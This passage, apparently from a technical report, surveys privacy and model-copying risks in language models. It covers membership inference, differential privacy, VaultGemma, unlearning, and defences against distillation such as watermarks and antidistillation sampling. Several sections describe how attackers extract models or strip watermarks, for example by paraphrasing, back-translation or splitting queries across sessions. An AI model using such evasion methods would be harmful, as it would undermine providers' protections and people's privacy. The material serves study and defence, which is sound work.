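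Another common error makes a model look less private than it is. Testers often train all their reference models on random halves of one fixed dataset. These models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would, so the bell curves are too narrow and members seem easier to recognise. If the choice of data caused all the variation between models, a true AUC of 0.69 would appear as 0.76. Jälkö and colleagues provide a correction that needs no further training.

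If an attack finds nothing, the tester should run it again with new reference models. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that repeated runs of the same attack often identified different people. At a false positive rate of 1% per run, several runs of the best attacks together found about five times as many members of the training data as a single run. False positives also add up across runs, so the tester has to recalculate the overall false positive rate.

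A stronger attack may also succeed where the first one failed. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, trained the target model further, rewarding it for reproducing the texts they wanted to test. The model tended to get better at reproducing texts from its original training data than other texts. On a set of Wikipedia articles chosen to reduce date differences between members and non-members, this method achieved an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the best attack that left the model unchanged. Several of their other tests separate members from non-members by date, so the larger gains on those tests are less reliable. The attacker must be able to train the model, which anyone who has downloaded its weights can do.

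As with tests of copying, the tester should report which attacks they tried and what access they had. If none of 300 planted records leaks, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true leak rate is below 1%, but only for similar records and the same attacks. A guarantee that also covers attacks not yet invented must come from the training method, as with differential privacy.

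## Limiting what training data can leak

An organisation can limit leaks when it collects training data, cleans the data, trains the model, serves the model's answers, or handles a request to remove a record. The early measures are usually cheaper and more reliable. A record that never enters the training data can't leak from the weights, but once a model has trained on a record, the record's influence is spread across the weights and nobody can simply delete it.

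### Collecting less

Suppose the pharmacy wants to fine-tune its assistant on three years of customer chats. The model could learn from the chats how customers phrase their questions, but it can learn about medicines from published leaflets, and it doesn't need anyone's address. Customers' details can stay in the prescription database, where the pharmacy can remove a customer by deleting a row.

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should train language models only on text meant for the general public. That would exclude much of the web, since people often post text for a narrower purpose or post other people's secrets. In one case they describe, a developer put contact details on GitHub and a language model later reproduced them. For private text, they suggest fine-tuning a model on a user's own data for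 that user alone.

Developers who collect less data from real conversations learn less about what people ask. They can also easily overlook needless personal data in the training files, because tests of answer quality don't detect it. To find it, a reviewer has to open a random sample of the files and check which task each field serves.

### Removing identifiers and duplicates

Software can find and remove phone numbers and card numbers by their format, and names with a trained classifier. This prevents the most obvious leaks with little effort. But Brown and colleagues point out that it can miss a social security number if someone spells out the digits. It can also remove too much. A program that deletes surnames from medical notes may delete "Parkinson" from "Parkinson's disease".

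Even a low error rate leaves many identifiers in a large collection. If the software finds 99% of 200,000 phone numbers, 2,000 remain. The pharmacy can estimate how many identifiers the software missed by having people mark them in a random sample of records. Even removing every identifier doesn't make every record anonymous, because a note about the only person in a village who has a rare disease identifies that person without a name.

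Removing duplicates helps because models memorise repeated text more readily. However, it also removes the copies of good documents that developers often add on purpose to give them more weight. Deduplication software that compares strings also misses paraphrases. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) added paraphrases to a set of invented author profiles, expanding it to two and four times its size, and on average the models memorised more details about the invented authors. The pharmacy can check for missed paraphrases by taking some of the invented customers it plants for its privacy test and adding reworded copies of them to the raw data. If the trained model reveals those customers more readily than the other invented ones, the software has missed copies.

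### The definition of differential privacy

Cleaning training data works only if a person or program recognises what is private. Differential privacy doesn't depend on that recognition, because it limits every record's influence on the model, whatever the record contains.

Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that *D* contains one extra record. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training method *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set *S* of possible models:

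Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no record can make a result more than 2.72 times as likely. With both at zero, no record has any effect, so the model learns nothing from the data.

The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the first limit fails. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) recommend in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that it be kept below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published one record at random out of a million could meet the definition with a δ of about one in a million, so δ should be much smaller than that.

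The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. An attacker who examines a model will answer "member" for some possible models and "non-member" for the rest. Let *S* be the set of models that get the answer "member". If the record was not in the training data, the probability of landing in *S* is the attack's false positive rate. If the record was in the data, that probability is the true positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives:

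true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) uses this limit to compare guarantees with real attacks. The table shows what the limit allows at a false positive rate of 1% and with δ close to zero.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% |
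| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

At ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which rules nothing out because no attack can find more than 100% of members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) includes a second limit, which comes from applying the definition of differential privacy to the answer "non-member". At ε = 8, this second limit still allows the attack to find up to 99.97% of members.

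### How private training works

Ordinary training takes a group of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's loss. The method that Abadi and colleagues describe, called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes this in several ways:

1. It picks a random group by including each example with a fixed probability.
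2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the group.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the expected group size *L*.
5. It updates the weights with the result and records the privacy cost of the step.

The noisy gradient is:

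g̃ = (1/*L*) × (Σ *g_i* / max(1, ‖*g_i*‖/*C*) + noise)

Here *g_i* is the gradient of example *i* and ‖*g_i*‖ is its length. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C*, where σ is a setting called the noise multiplier.

Suppose the clipping limit *C* is 1. A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Clipping therefore limits how much an unusual record can change the weights, and the noise masks its remaining influence.

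The amount of noise added is the same for any group size, so dividing by a larger size leaves less noise in each number. With σ = 1, a group of 100 leaves noise of 0.01, while a group of 500,000 leaves 0.000002. Private training therefore works best with very large groups, which need a lot of data and computing power.

Each training step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Adding up the worst case for every step greatly overstates the total. Abadi and colleagues introduced a more exact calculation. For an example training run of 10,000 steps, each using about 1% of the data, the best earlier method gave ε = 9.34 and theirs gave ε = 1.26.

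### Why the same epsilon can mean different risks

Epsilon is a proven upper limit on how much a model can leak, so the actual leak may be much smaller. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier of shopping records. Basic accounting gave ε = 8,421, and better accounting gave ε = 10. In theory, even ε = 10 allows an almost perfect attack, but the attack they tried identified 7.8% of the records used in training at a false positive rate of 5%, which is little better than guessing. That attack was weak, so the true risk lies somewhere between its result and the theoretical limit.

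The limit set by differential privacy also has to hold against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who knows only the population the records came from. It studies a method that chooses among options at random, favouring those that fit the data better. For some populations, a guarantee of ε = 7.5 protected people against this attacker as well as ε = 0.1 would, so the attacker could correctly guess whether a record was in the dataset at most 52.5% of the time. This extra protection shrank when people in the data differed more from one another, so it is least dependable for people with unusual records, who are already the most exposed.

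Hu and colleagues found that ε is a poor guide to how much a model has memorised. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the invented author profiles with different training settings, calibrated to the same ε, and kept only models that had learned the task well. At ε = 8, some models with 7 billion parameters could name the genre of over 80% of those authors tested, while others revealed little. Choosing settings for the best performance also tended to increase memorisation. A provider that has tested one model at ε = 8 therefore can't assume that its next model will be as safe, even at a lower ε.

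### Which unit the guarantee protects

A guarantee for one record may give little protection to a person who contributed hundreds. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, illustrate this with emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had two records in the training data, but one had 5,049. By the simplest calculation, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes *k* × ε for *k* records, and δ grows too. If ε = 1 for each record, someone with ten emails has a guarantee of only ε = 10. More exact calculations for DP-SGD give stronger guarantees, but the protection still weakens with each additional record.

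Training can protect each person equally if it clips the combined gradient of all the records it uses from that person, or if it caps the number of records per person and adds enough noise to cover them all. Both methods make the model worse. Chua and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity rose from 19.5 without differential privacy to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. The pharmacy should still protect each customer rather than each chat, because a regular customer's chats may all mention the same illness.

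### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, so the guarantee is weaker for a whole document, and weaker still for a person who appears in several documents.

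Google trained the model on 2,048 specialised chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each group. It planned the training using *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that, for a given amount of computing power, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. The paper also found that more computing power sometimes hardly helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a higher ε.

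The technical report compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap. The largest relative loss is in general knowledge, probably because each fact has to be learned from particular documents.

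Google also ran the 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages. VaultGemma never reproduced one, even allowing for small differences, while all the ordinary Gemma models sometimes did. But a model is unlikely to memorise most passages in a random sample like this.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested harder cases, 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Outsiders can't confirm that VaultGemma trained on these passages, but one that it completed was a long string of random-looking characters, and it could hardly have guessed the second half. The result is consistent with Google's guarantee, because ε = 2 applies to only one sequence. By the simple calculation,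 ε rises to 10 for five copies, which rules out almost nothing.

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They recommend protecting each user's data as a whole wherever a developer can tell which data belongs to which user.

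### Invented facts, and private training since VaultGemma

A privately trained model may still make claims about facts it failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which was trained on the same mix of data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the articles used for checking were written after its release.

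They also taught a small model invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even at 60 appearances per pass. The pharmacy therefore shouldn't rely on private training to teach its assistant about drug interactions. It can teach the interactions from public leaflets without noise, and use private training only for what it needs from the chats.

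More recent work has often applied differential privacy to fine-tuning, where the private dataset is smaller and the model already has its general knowledge. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a large model that completes programmers' code. Google researchers presented tools for private fine-tuning on cloud services at a 2026 conference (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*). Private fine-tuning does not protect people whose data was in the original training set, so a provider that calls such a model "private" should specify which data the guarantee covers.

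Some organisations fine-tune a model on private data solely to generate synthetic text, then release the text instead of the model. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, found that synthetic text can also leak information about the private data. They planted invented emails in the private data and trained a second model on the synthetic text alone. A membership test on the second model could still detect planted emails. Most of their models were trained without differential privacy, so the results mainly apply to that case. The same test can check a model trained with differential privacy. Planting several copies of an email shows how well the training protects a secret shared by a small group.

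### Secrets that appear in other people's documents

Brown and colleagues object that differential privacy protects defined units of data, but secrets in ordinary language don't stay within those units. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob mentions it to Charlie. Removing everything Alice wrote would leave her secret in Bob's messages. A guarantee for each user means only that the model would be much the same without that user's text, so it may do little to protect Alice's secret.

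The guarantee also weakens as more people write about a secret, even though the secret may be just as sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for about a year before publishing anything. A model trained on their emails could have learned what they were investigating, even with a strong guarantee for each journalist, because differential privacy doesn't distinguish a secret shared by many people from public knowledge.

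Developers could protect a larger unit, such as all the conversations Alice took part in. This would cover Bob's replies to her but still miss his messages to Charlie. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) instead protects marked passages, and guarantees that an attacker can't easily tell whether the model trained on a secret or on a blank in its place. But somebody has to find and mark the secrets first, which is also the problem with cleaning the data, and the paper acknowledges that one secret may reveal another.

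Differential privacy works better when each person's secrets stay in that person's own records. Brown and colleagues accept that it suits data such as search histories, and that a model trained with it protects privacy better than the same model trained without it. Their objection is strongest against a provider that promises its users complete privacy. Most of the pharmacy's customers write about their own health, but some ask on behalf of a parent or child, who may appear in several relatives' chats. The pharmacy could leave the chats about relatives out of the training data and use differential privacy for the rest.

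### Filtering what the model writes

A provider can also filter answers before users see them, by comparing each answer with an index of the training text and blocking any that shares a long run of tokens with it. This stops verbatim copying without retraining the model or reducing what it has learned. The filter takes some computing time and sometimes blocks harmless quotations.

Slight changes can defeat such a filter. In the test by Diwan and colleagues, VaultGemma completed 12.7% of passages with at most a tenth of the tokens different, including 7.6% exactly. A filter that blocked only exact 50-token matches would therefore have let through about 40% of these copies. Blocking shorter matches would catch more, but if five of the 50 tokens change at even intervals, the longest unchanged run is eight tokens, or about six words. A filter that blocked every six-word run found in the training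 data would block a great deal of ordinary English.

A filter that matches strings cannot catch a paraphrase, whatever its settings. If the training data contains "Alice is getting a divorce", then "Alice and her husband are ending their marriage" reveals the same fact in almost entirely different words. A filter that compared meanings would need information about which facts are private, and it might also block an answer to Alice herself. Testers should therefore count how many planted facts a reader can learn from the answers, as well as how many strings match.

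If the filter blocks only text from the training data, it can reveal what that data contains. An attacker can ask the model to repeat a passage and learn from a refusal that the passage was in the data. The filter also gives no protection once outsiders have the weights, because they can run the model without it.

### Removing data after training

People sometimes ask for their data to be erased after a model has trained on it. The surest way is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but this is very expensive for a large model. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives this cost as the reason for research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of selected data from a trained model. The paper also shows that an attacker can design removal requests to change the model's reasoning and answers. Providers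 therefore have to check requests before acting on them.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the usual way to make a model forget data, which is to fine-tune it on that data while preserving its performance on everything else. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by changing the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. This may stop the model from producing the text without removing all the information behind it.

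Unlearning can look almost perfect in a direct test. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that scored 0.970 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and remaining ability, tested with facts about invented authors. The best rival method, PDU, scored 0.828. Both methods did worse after the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forgotten data again. This is a severe test, because an attacker who has the forgotten data has little need to extract it, and any model can learn facts from new training. A fair comparison would include a model that had never seen the data. If the unlearned model learns the facts much faster than that model, some trace of them probably remained.

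A more worrying case is "benign relearning", in which forgotten information returns after training on harmless text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies similar sentence structure in the harmless and forgotten text as a hidden cause. If that holds for personal data, a customer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary letters could unintentionally restore some of the information from other letters that the provider had removed. After unlearning, a provider should therefore fine-tune a test copy on harmless text worded similarly to the removed text, then repeat the extraction and membership tests.

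The pharmacy can avoid most of this difficulty by planning for deletion before it trains. If it keeps the original model and stores its fine-tuning separately, it can discard the fine-tuned part every few months and train a new one without the chats customers have asked it to remove. Retraining on a few thousand chats takes far less computation than retraining a whole language model. If a removal is urgent, the pharmacy can stop using the old version until the new one is ready. It can't recall copies of the weights that others have already downloaded.

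## Changing or marking a model's answers to hinder copying

A surrogate learns from the answers a provider sends to its customers, so the provider can try to hinder copying by changing those answers. The provider might aim to reveal less information, to make the answers worse as training material, or to mark them so that it can recognise a surrogate later. Discussions of "distillation defences" often confuse these aims, although each needs its own measure of success. For example, a watermark can work perfectly in a surrogate that is as capable as the original, and a surrogate whose training was spoiled by altered answers may contain nothing that identifies their source.

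### Returning less information

A provider that withholds probability scores or hides reasoning gives its customers less information, but they still get the model's real answer. Rounding the scores is a milder restriction. In the earlier logistic regression example, an attacker worked out weights of 1 and 2 from the scores 0.731 and 0.881. If the service rounded scores to two decimal places, the attacker would get 0.99 and 1.99, almost the correct weights. Rounding to one decimal place would give 0.85 and 2.20, but honest customers couldn't tell a 6% risk from a 14% risk.

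Restrictions like these stop only attacks that need the withheld information. To hinder a surrogate that learns from plain text, the provider has to change the text itself.

### Making answers worse as training material

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed choosing tokens that still fit the answer but harm a model trained on them. The provider doesn't know which surrogate the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in:

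1. The provider measures the proxy's loss on a set of problems and calculates which small change to its weights would increase that loss fastest.
2. It saves a second proxy with the weights shifted slightly in that direction. This shifted proxy is a little worse at the problems.
3. Before the main model chooses each token, the provider runs both proxies on the text so far and compares the probabilities they give to every possible next token.
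4. It raises the scores of tokens that the shifted proxy finds more likely than the original proxy does, lowers the scores of the others, and then picks a token at random as usual.

As a formula:

Δ = (log *p*(shifted proxy) − log *p*(proxy)) / ε

adjusted score = log *p*(main model) / τ + λ × Δ

Here ε is the size of the shift, τ sets how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the main model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and Δ is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the probabilities become 36% and 64%, so the model now usually picks the token that is worse for a student.

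The method relies on a symmetry. Training on a token moves a model's weights in the direction that makes that token more likely. If that move would increase the loss, then a small move that increases the loss also makes the token more likely. The provider can therefore check the whole vocabulary by running two small models instead of training on each token separately.

Savani and colleagues used different models as the main model, the proxy and the student. In one comparison, the main model still solved 70% of problems at a setting where training on its answers made the student perform worse than it did without distillation. Making the main model's choices more random harmed the student as much only when the main model's accuracy fell to 20%.

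### Marking answers so that a surrogate carries the mark

A watermark leaves the surrogate's abilities alone and tries to make its origin detectable. One common scheme works like this:

1. Before each token, software combines the preceding few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to select a quarter of the vocabulary, known as the green tokens.
2. The software adds 2 to the logit of every green token, and the model then picks a token as usual.
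3. Later, the provider has a suspected surrogate write some text and uses the key to count the green tokens in it.

If the green tokens would otherwise have had 25% of the probability, they now have about 71%. A surrogate trained on such answers can become slightly more likely to produce green tokens. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens and 300 are green. A model without the mark would produce about 250 on average, with a standard deviation of 13.7. Its probability of producing 300 or more, the test's *p*-value, is only about 0.01%. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that detected such traces even when only a small part of the training data was marked.

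### The October 2026 benchmark

Researchers have mostly tested these methods separately, with different models and query budgets. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and ten defences under matched conditions. The attackers saw only text and could normally ask 1,000 questions. The researchers copied Llama 3.3 70B into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to compare attacks, and Qwen2.5 72B into Qwen2.5 7B to test defences.

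The table gives each surrogate's average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Similarity measures how close the surrogate's answers are in meaning to the target's, with 1 for identical text and about 0 for unrelated text. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that repeat within an answer.

| Attack | How the surrogate learns | Accuracy | Similarity | Repetition |
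|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Prefers the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | Imitates the target's answers directly | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Imitates only the answer text extracted from replies to templated questions | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Imitates answers to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | Compares its own attempts with the target's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
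| GAD | Trains against a second model that tries to tell the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

The top three methods are about equally accurate, and the ranking also depends on the measure. QEDKS came first on similarity, while Model Leeching solved about as many problems as the leaders, though its answers hardly resembled the target's. GAD came last overall but did best on school mathematics. The more elaborate training methods were not generally better than plain imitation.

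More queries didn't reliably help either. SeqKD's accuracy was 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000, and its similarity fell to 0.139 at 10,000. The benchmark doesn't include the surrogate's score before training, so it's unclear how much of the 61% came from the target. The flat results suggest that Llama 3.1 8B already had most of this ability.

Three of the defences try to make the target's answers less useful for training. They are antidistillation sampling; DOGe, which retrains the target's last layer to mislead students; and Trace Rewriting, which uses a language model to rewrite each finished answer. Liu and colleagues tested them against three of the six attacks. The table shows how each defence changed the surrogate's accuracy, in percentage points.

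| Attack | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only one of these nine changes is larger than about a point, and many of the others could be due to chance. A provider that had tested antidistillation sampling only against QEDKS would have thought it useful, but it did almost nothing against the simpler SeqKD. Similarly, two of the benchmark's three query detectors, which look for suspicious questions, caught all of QEDKS's traffic but little or none of SeqKD's.

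### Ownership tests and false accusations

The other four defences try to detect whether a model is a copy. Three of them, ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity, put a mark in the answers. Radioactivity uses the green-token scheme with the settings described above. The table shows its *p*-values for surrogates trained on unmarked and marked answers. A working test would give high values in the first column and very low ones in the second.

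| Attack | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

For QEDKS, the test gave overwhelming evidence of a mark in a surrogate trained without marked answers. For SODA, it would have flagged the unmarked surrogate but not the marked one at the usual 5% threshold. The QEDKS result may be due to stock phrases that recur across answers, because a simple count treats each repeat as new evidence. ADFP gave no convincing evidence of a mark in any surrogate, and GINSEW clearly separated marked from unmarked surrogates only for QEDKS.

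The fourth method, DuFFin, needs no mark. It asks the target and the suspected copy the same multiple-choice questions and counts how often their answers match. In a test with 508 questions, the three real copies matched the target on 25%, 25% and 47%. But capable models often give the same answer because both are right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Liu and colleagues had not trained on the target's answers, matched on 70.5%. Some resemblance is expected because it belongs to the same model family as the target, but Mistral 7B, from another company, also scored higher than two of the copies.

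A provider that relied on such a test could accuse an innocent competitor. Even a correctly calibrated test would flag about ten of 200 innocent models at the 5% threshold. A model can also acquire a genuine mark by accident, if its developer trains it on web text that includes marked answers posted by customers. Liu and colleagues also cite research on forgery, in which someone deliberately reproduces another provider's mark.

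Some of these errors are easy to check for. The provider can run the same count with 999 random keys that it has never used. If a model wasn't trained on marked text, the real key would get the highest count only about once in 1,000 tests, so this check works even if the formula for the *p*-value is wrong. The provider should also test models released before it began marking its answers. Even after these checks, a positive result shows only that marked text was in the training data, and the provider needs other evidence of who collected it.

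### Paraphrase and back-translation

A copier can try to remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tested this with a paraphrasing model and with a program that translated each answer into French and back into English. The table shows the effect on SeqKD surrogates when the target used the Radioactivity mark.

| Training answers | *p*-value | Accuracy | Similarity |
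|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 0.309 | 58.1% | 0.377 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 0.528 | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| Marked, then translated and back | 0.797 | 48.6% | 0.088 |

Rewriting weakened the trace but also made the copy worse, with back-translation lowering its accuracy by more than nine points. This does little to help the provider, because the trace was already too weak to serve as evidence before any rewriting (*p* = 0.309). A copier might also lose less accuracy by rewriting with a stronger language model.

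The benchmark also targeted only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and tested the defences with only 1,000 queries. The operation against OpenAI in July 2026 sent 16,000 matching prompts in two days, and a mark might pass to a surrogate more reliably with that much data. Antidistillation sampling was designed for long reasoning traces, but none of the targets were specialised reasoning models, so the benchmark may understate how well the method works.

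### Surrogates that keep training

All of these tests measured the surrogate straight after it had learned from the target's answers. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious competitor would then train the surrogate further with reinforcement learning. In September 2026 they reported how this extra training affects antidistillation sampling. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests for two small surrogates.

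| What the surrogate learned from | Accuracy the target lost | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copied answers | – | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered answers | 0% | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Slightly altered answers | 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Moderately altered answers | 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
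| Heavily altered answers | 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

"Before" and "after" refer to reinforcement learning, and the target's losses are relative to its normal accuracy. Slight and moderate alterations clearly damaged the Qwen surrogate (0.5 billion parameters) at first, but reinforcement learning erased the damage. The Qwen model reached 40.3% by reinforcement learning alone, and even unaltered answers added only 0.3 points, so the defence had very little to protect. It had somewhat more to protect on Minerva, one of the harder tests, where unaltered answers added 2.5 points and moderately altered ones added 2.3.

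The altered answers did lasting damage to the 3-billion-parameter Llama surrogate, leaving it worse off than if it had copied nothing. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that it may simply have learned from a worse teacher. Their title, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, is therefore too strong for this defence.

The evidence is better for the finding that, after reinforcement learning, summaries are about as useful to a copier as full hidden traces. It comes from the harder tests, with Llama surrogates trained on reasoning rebuilt from the summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. When the model that rebuilt the reasoning had no summaries, its output gave the surrogate no advantage, so the useful information came from the summaries. In a related experiment with open models, full traces became slightly more useful than summaries after a second round of training.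 These experiments covered only mathematics and surrogates of up to 3 billion parameters.

The likely explanation is that copied answers only have to help a surrogate solve a hard problem occasionally. Reinforcement learning then rewards the successful attempts and makes them more frequent. If a defence leaves the main steps of a solution readable, the copied answers are probably still good enough to train a surrogate this way.

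### Copiers who choose what to learn from

A copier can also ignore answers that look harmful. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat copying as a game in which every answer has a value *v*, meaning how much it helps a surrogate that trains on it. The provider wants valuable answers to be rarer but has to stay close to the model's normal behaviour. The copier can give valuable answers more weight in training but can't use answers it never received. Under these limits, the best moves are:

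provider: released probability ∝ normal probability × exp(−λ*v*)

copier: training weight ∝ released probability × exp(η*v*)

λ and η set how strongly each side acts. If the copier judges value the same way as the provider, putting one formula into the other gives normal probability × exp((η − λ)*v*), so the defence cancels out when η equals λ. A real copier has a limited number of answers and can only estimate their value, so it would recover only part of what the defence removed.

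In experiments with mathematics problems, that part was large. Against the strongest defences, surrogates that weighted the answers were about 50% more accurate than surrogates that treated all answers equally (for example, scoring 30% instead of 20%). Some of the altered reasoning consisted of one word repeated, and the weighting largely excluded such text from training.

Allouah and colleagues also propose a faster defence, Product-of-Experts, which avoids tokens to which the main model assigns a much higher probability than a small proxy model does. On school mathematics it took about 1.6 times the normal generation time, compared with 2.9 times for the leading method. Its protection looked weaker against a passive copier, but the gap narrowed considerably when the copier weighted the answers. The team did not test either defence against a copier who adds reinforcement learning.

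### Shared randomness, honeypots and calibrated noise

Diao and colleagues control the randomness used to generate answers, without altering the answers afterward. Their method sorts questions into groups by meaning. Every account's first question in a group uses the same random seed, every account's second question uses another, and so on. One account sees normal variety, but a copier who asks similar questions from many accounts gets answers that depend on the same random choices. In the simplest version, with *K* accounts asking *T* questions each, the copier learns as if from *T* answers instead of *K* × *T*. For 100 accounts with 1,000 questions each, the theoretical limit on the surrogate's error on new cases is ten times looser. The protection weakens if the copier's questions cover many groups.

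The defence had a moderate effect. A Llama surrogate's score on school mathematics rose from 43.6% to 73.4% when trained on ordinary answers, and to 62.7% with the defence. Across five combinations of model and test, surrogates kept 56% to 81% of their usual gain. Diao and colleagues tested the defence with mistakes in the grouping, but not against a copier who deliberately arranges questions to avoid shared randomness.

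Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to waste the copier's query budget. When a session looks suspicious, the provider adds a sentence to its answers that mentions an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. An automated copier that picks its next question from topics in earlier answers then asks about the obscure topic, and each answer leads it to more topics of the same kind. After 500 queries to GPT-4.1, the copy's agreement with it on a medical exam was 54.1% with this defense, compared with 62.3% without it.

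The tests included copiers who knew about the trap. Filtering out irrelevant answers backfired because the filter also discarded useful ones. But splitting the queries over 20 sessions cut the trap's effect from 8.2 points to 1.1, which is within the variation between runs. The trap also has almost no effect on a copier who uses a fixed list of questions.

In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the scores that suspected copiers receive. The same amount of noise affects some models more than others, so they scale it by the typical gap between a model's two highest scores. This lets a provider choose how accurate the altered service should be. At a setting meant to keep 75% of an image classifier's accuracy, a surrogate (the copier's model) reached 49.3% accuracy instead of 59.7%. In a test with language models, copying no longer improved two of the three surrogates.

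Because the noise averages to zero, a copier can remove it by repeating questions. Averaging *M* answers divides the variance of the noise by *M*. With 16 repeats, a surrogate reached 60.4%, against 60.5% with no defence. Adding the same noise each time a question was repeated kept the surrogate at 50.3%. Wang and colleagues accept that a copier could get fresh noise by rewording the question, but they didn't test this. If the service returns only labels, noise has no effect unless it changes the label.

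### What honest users lose

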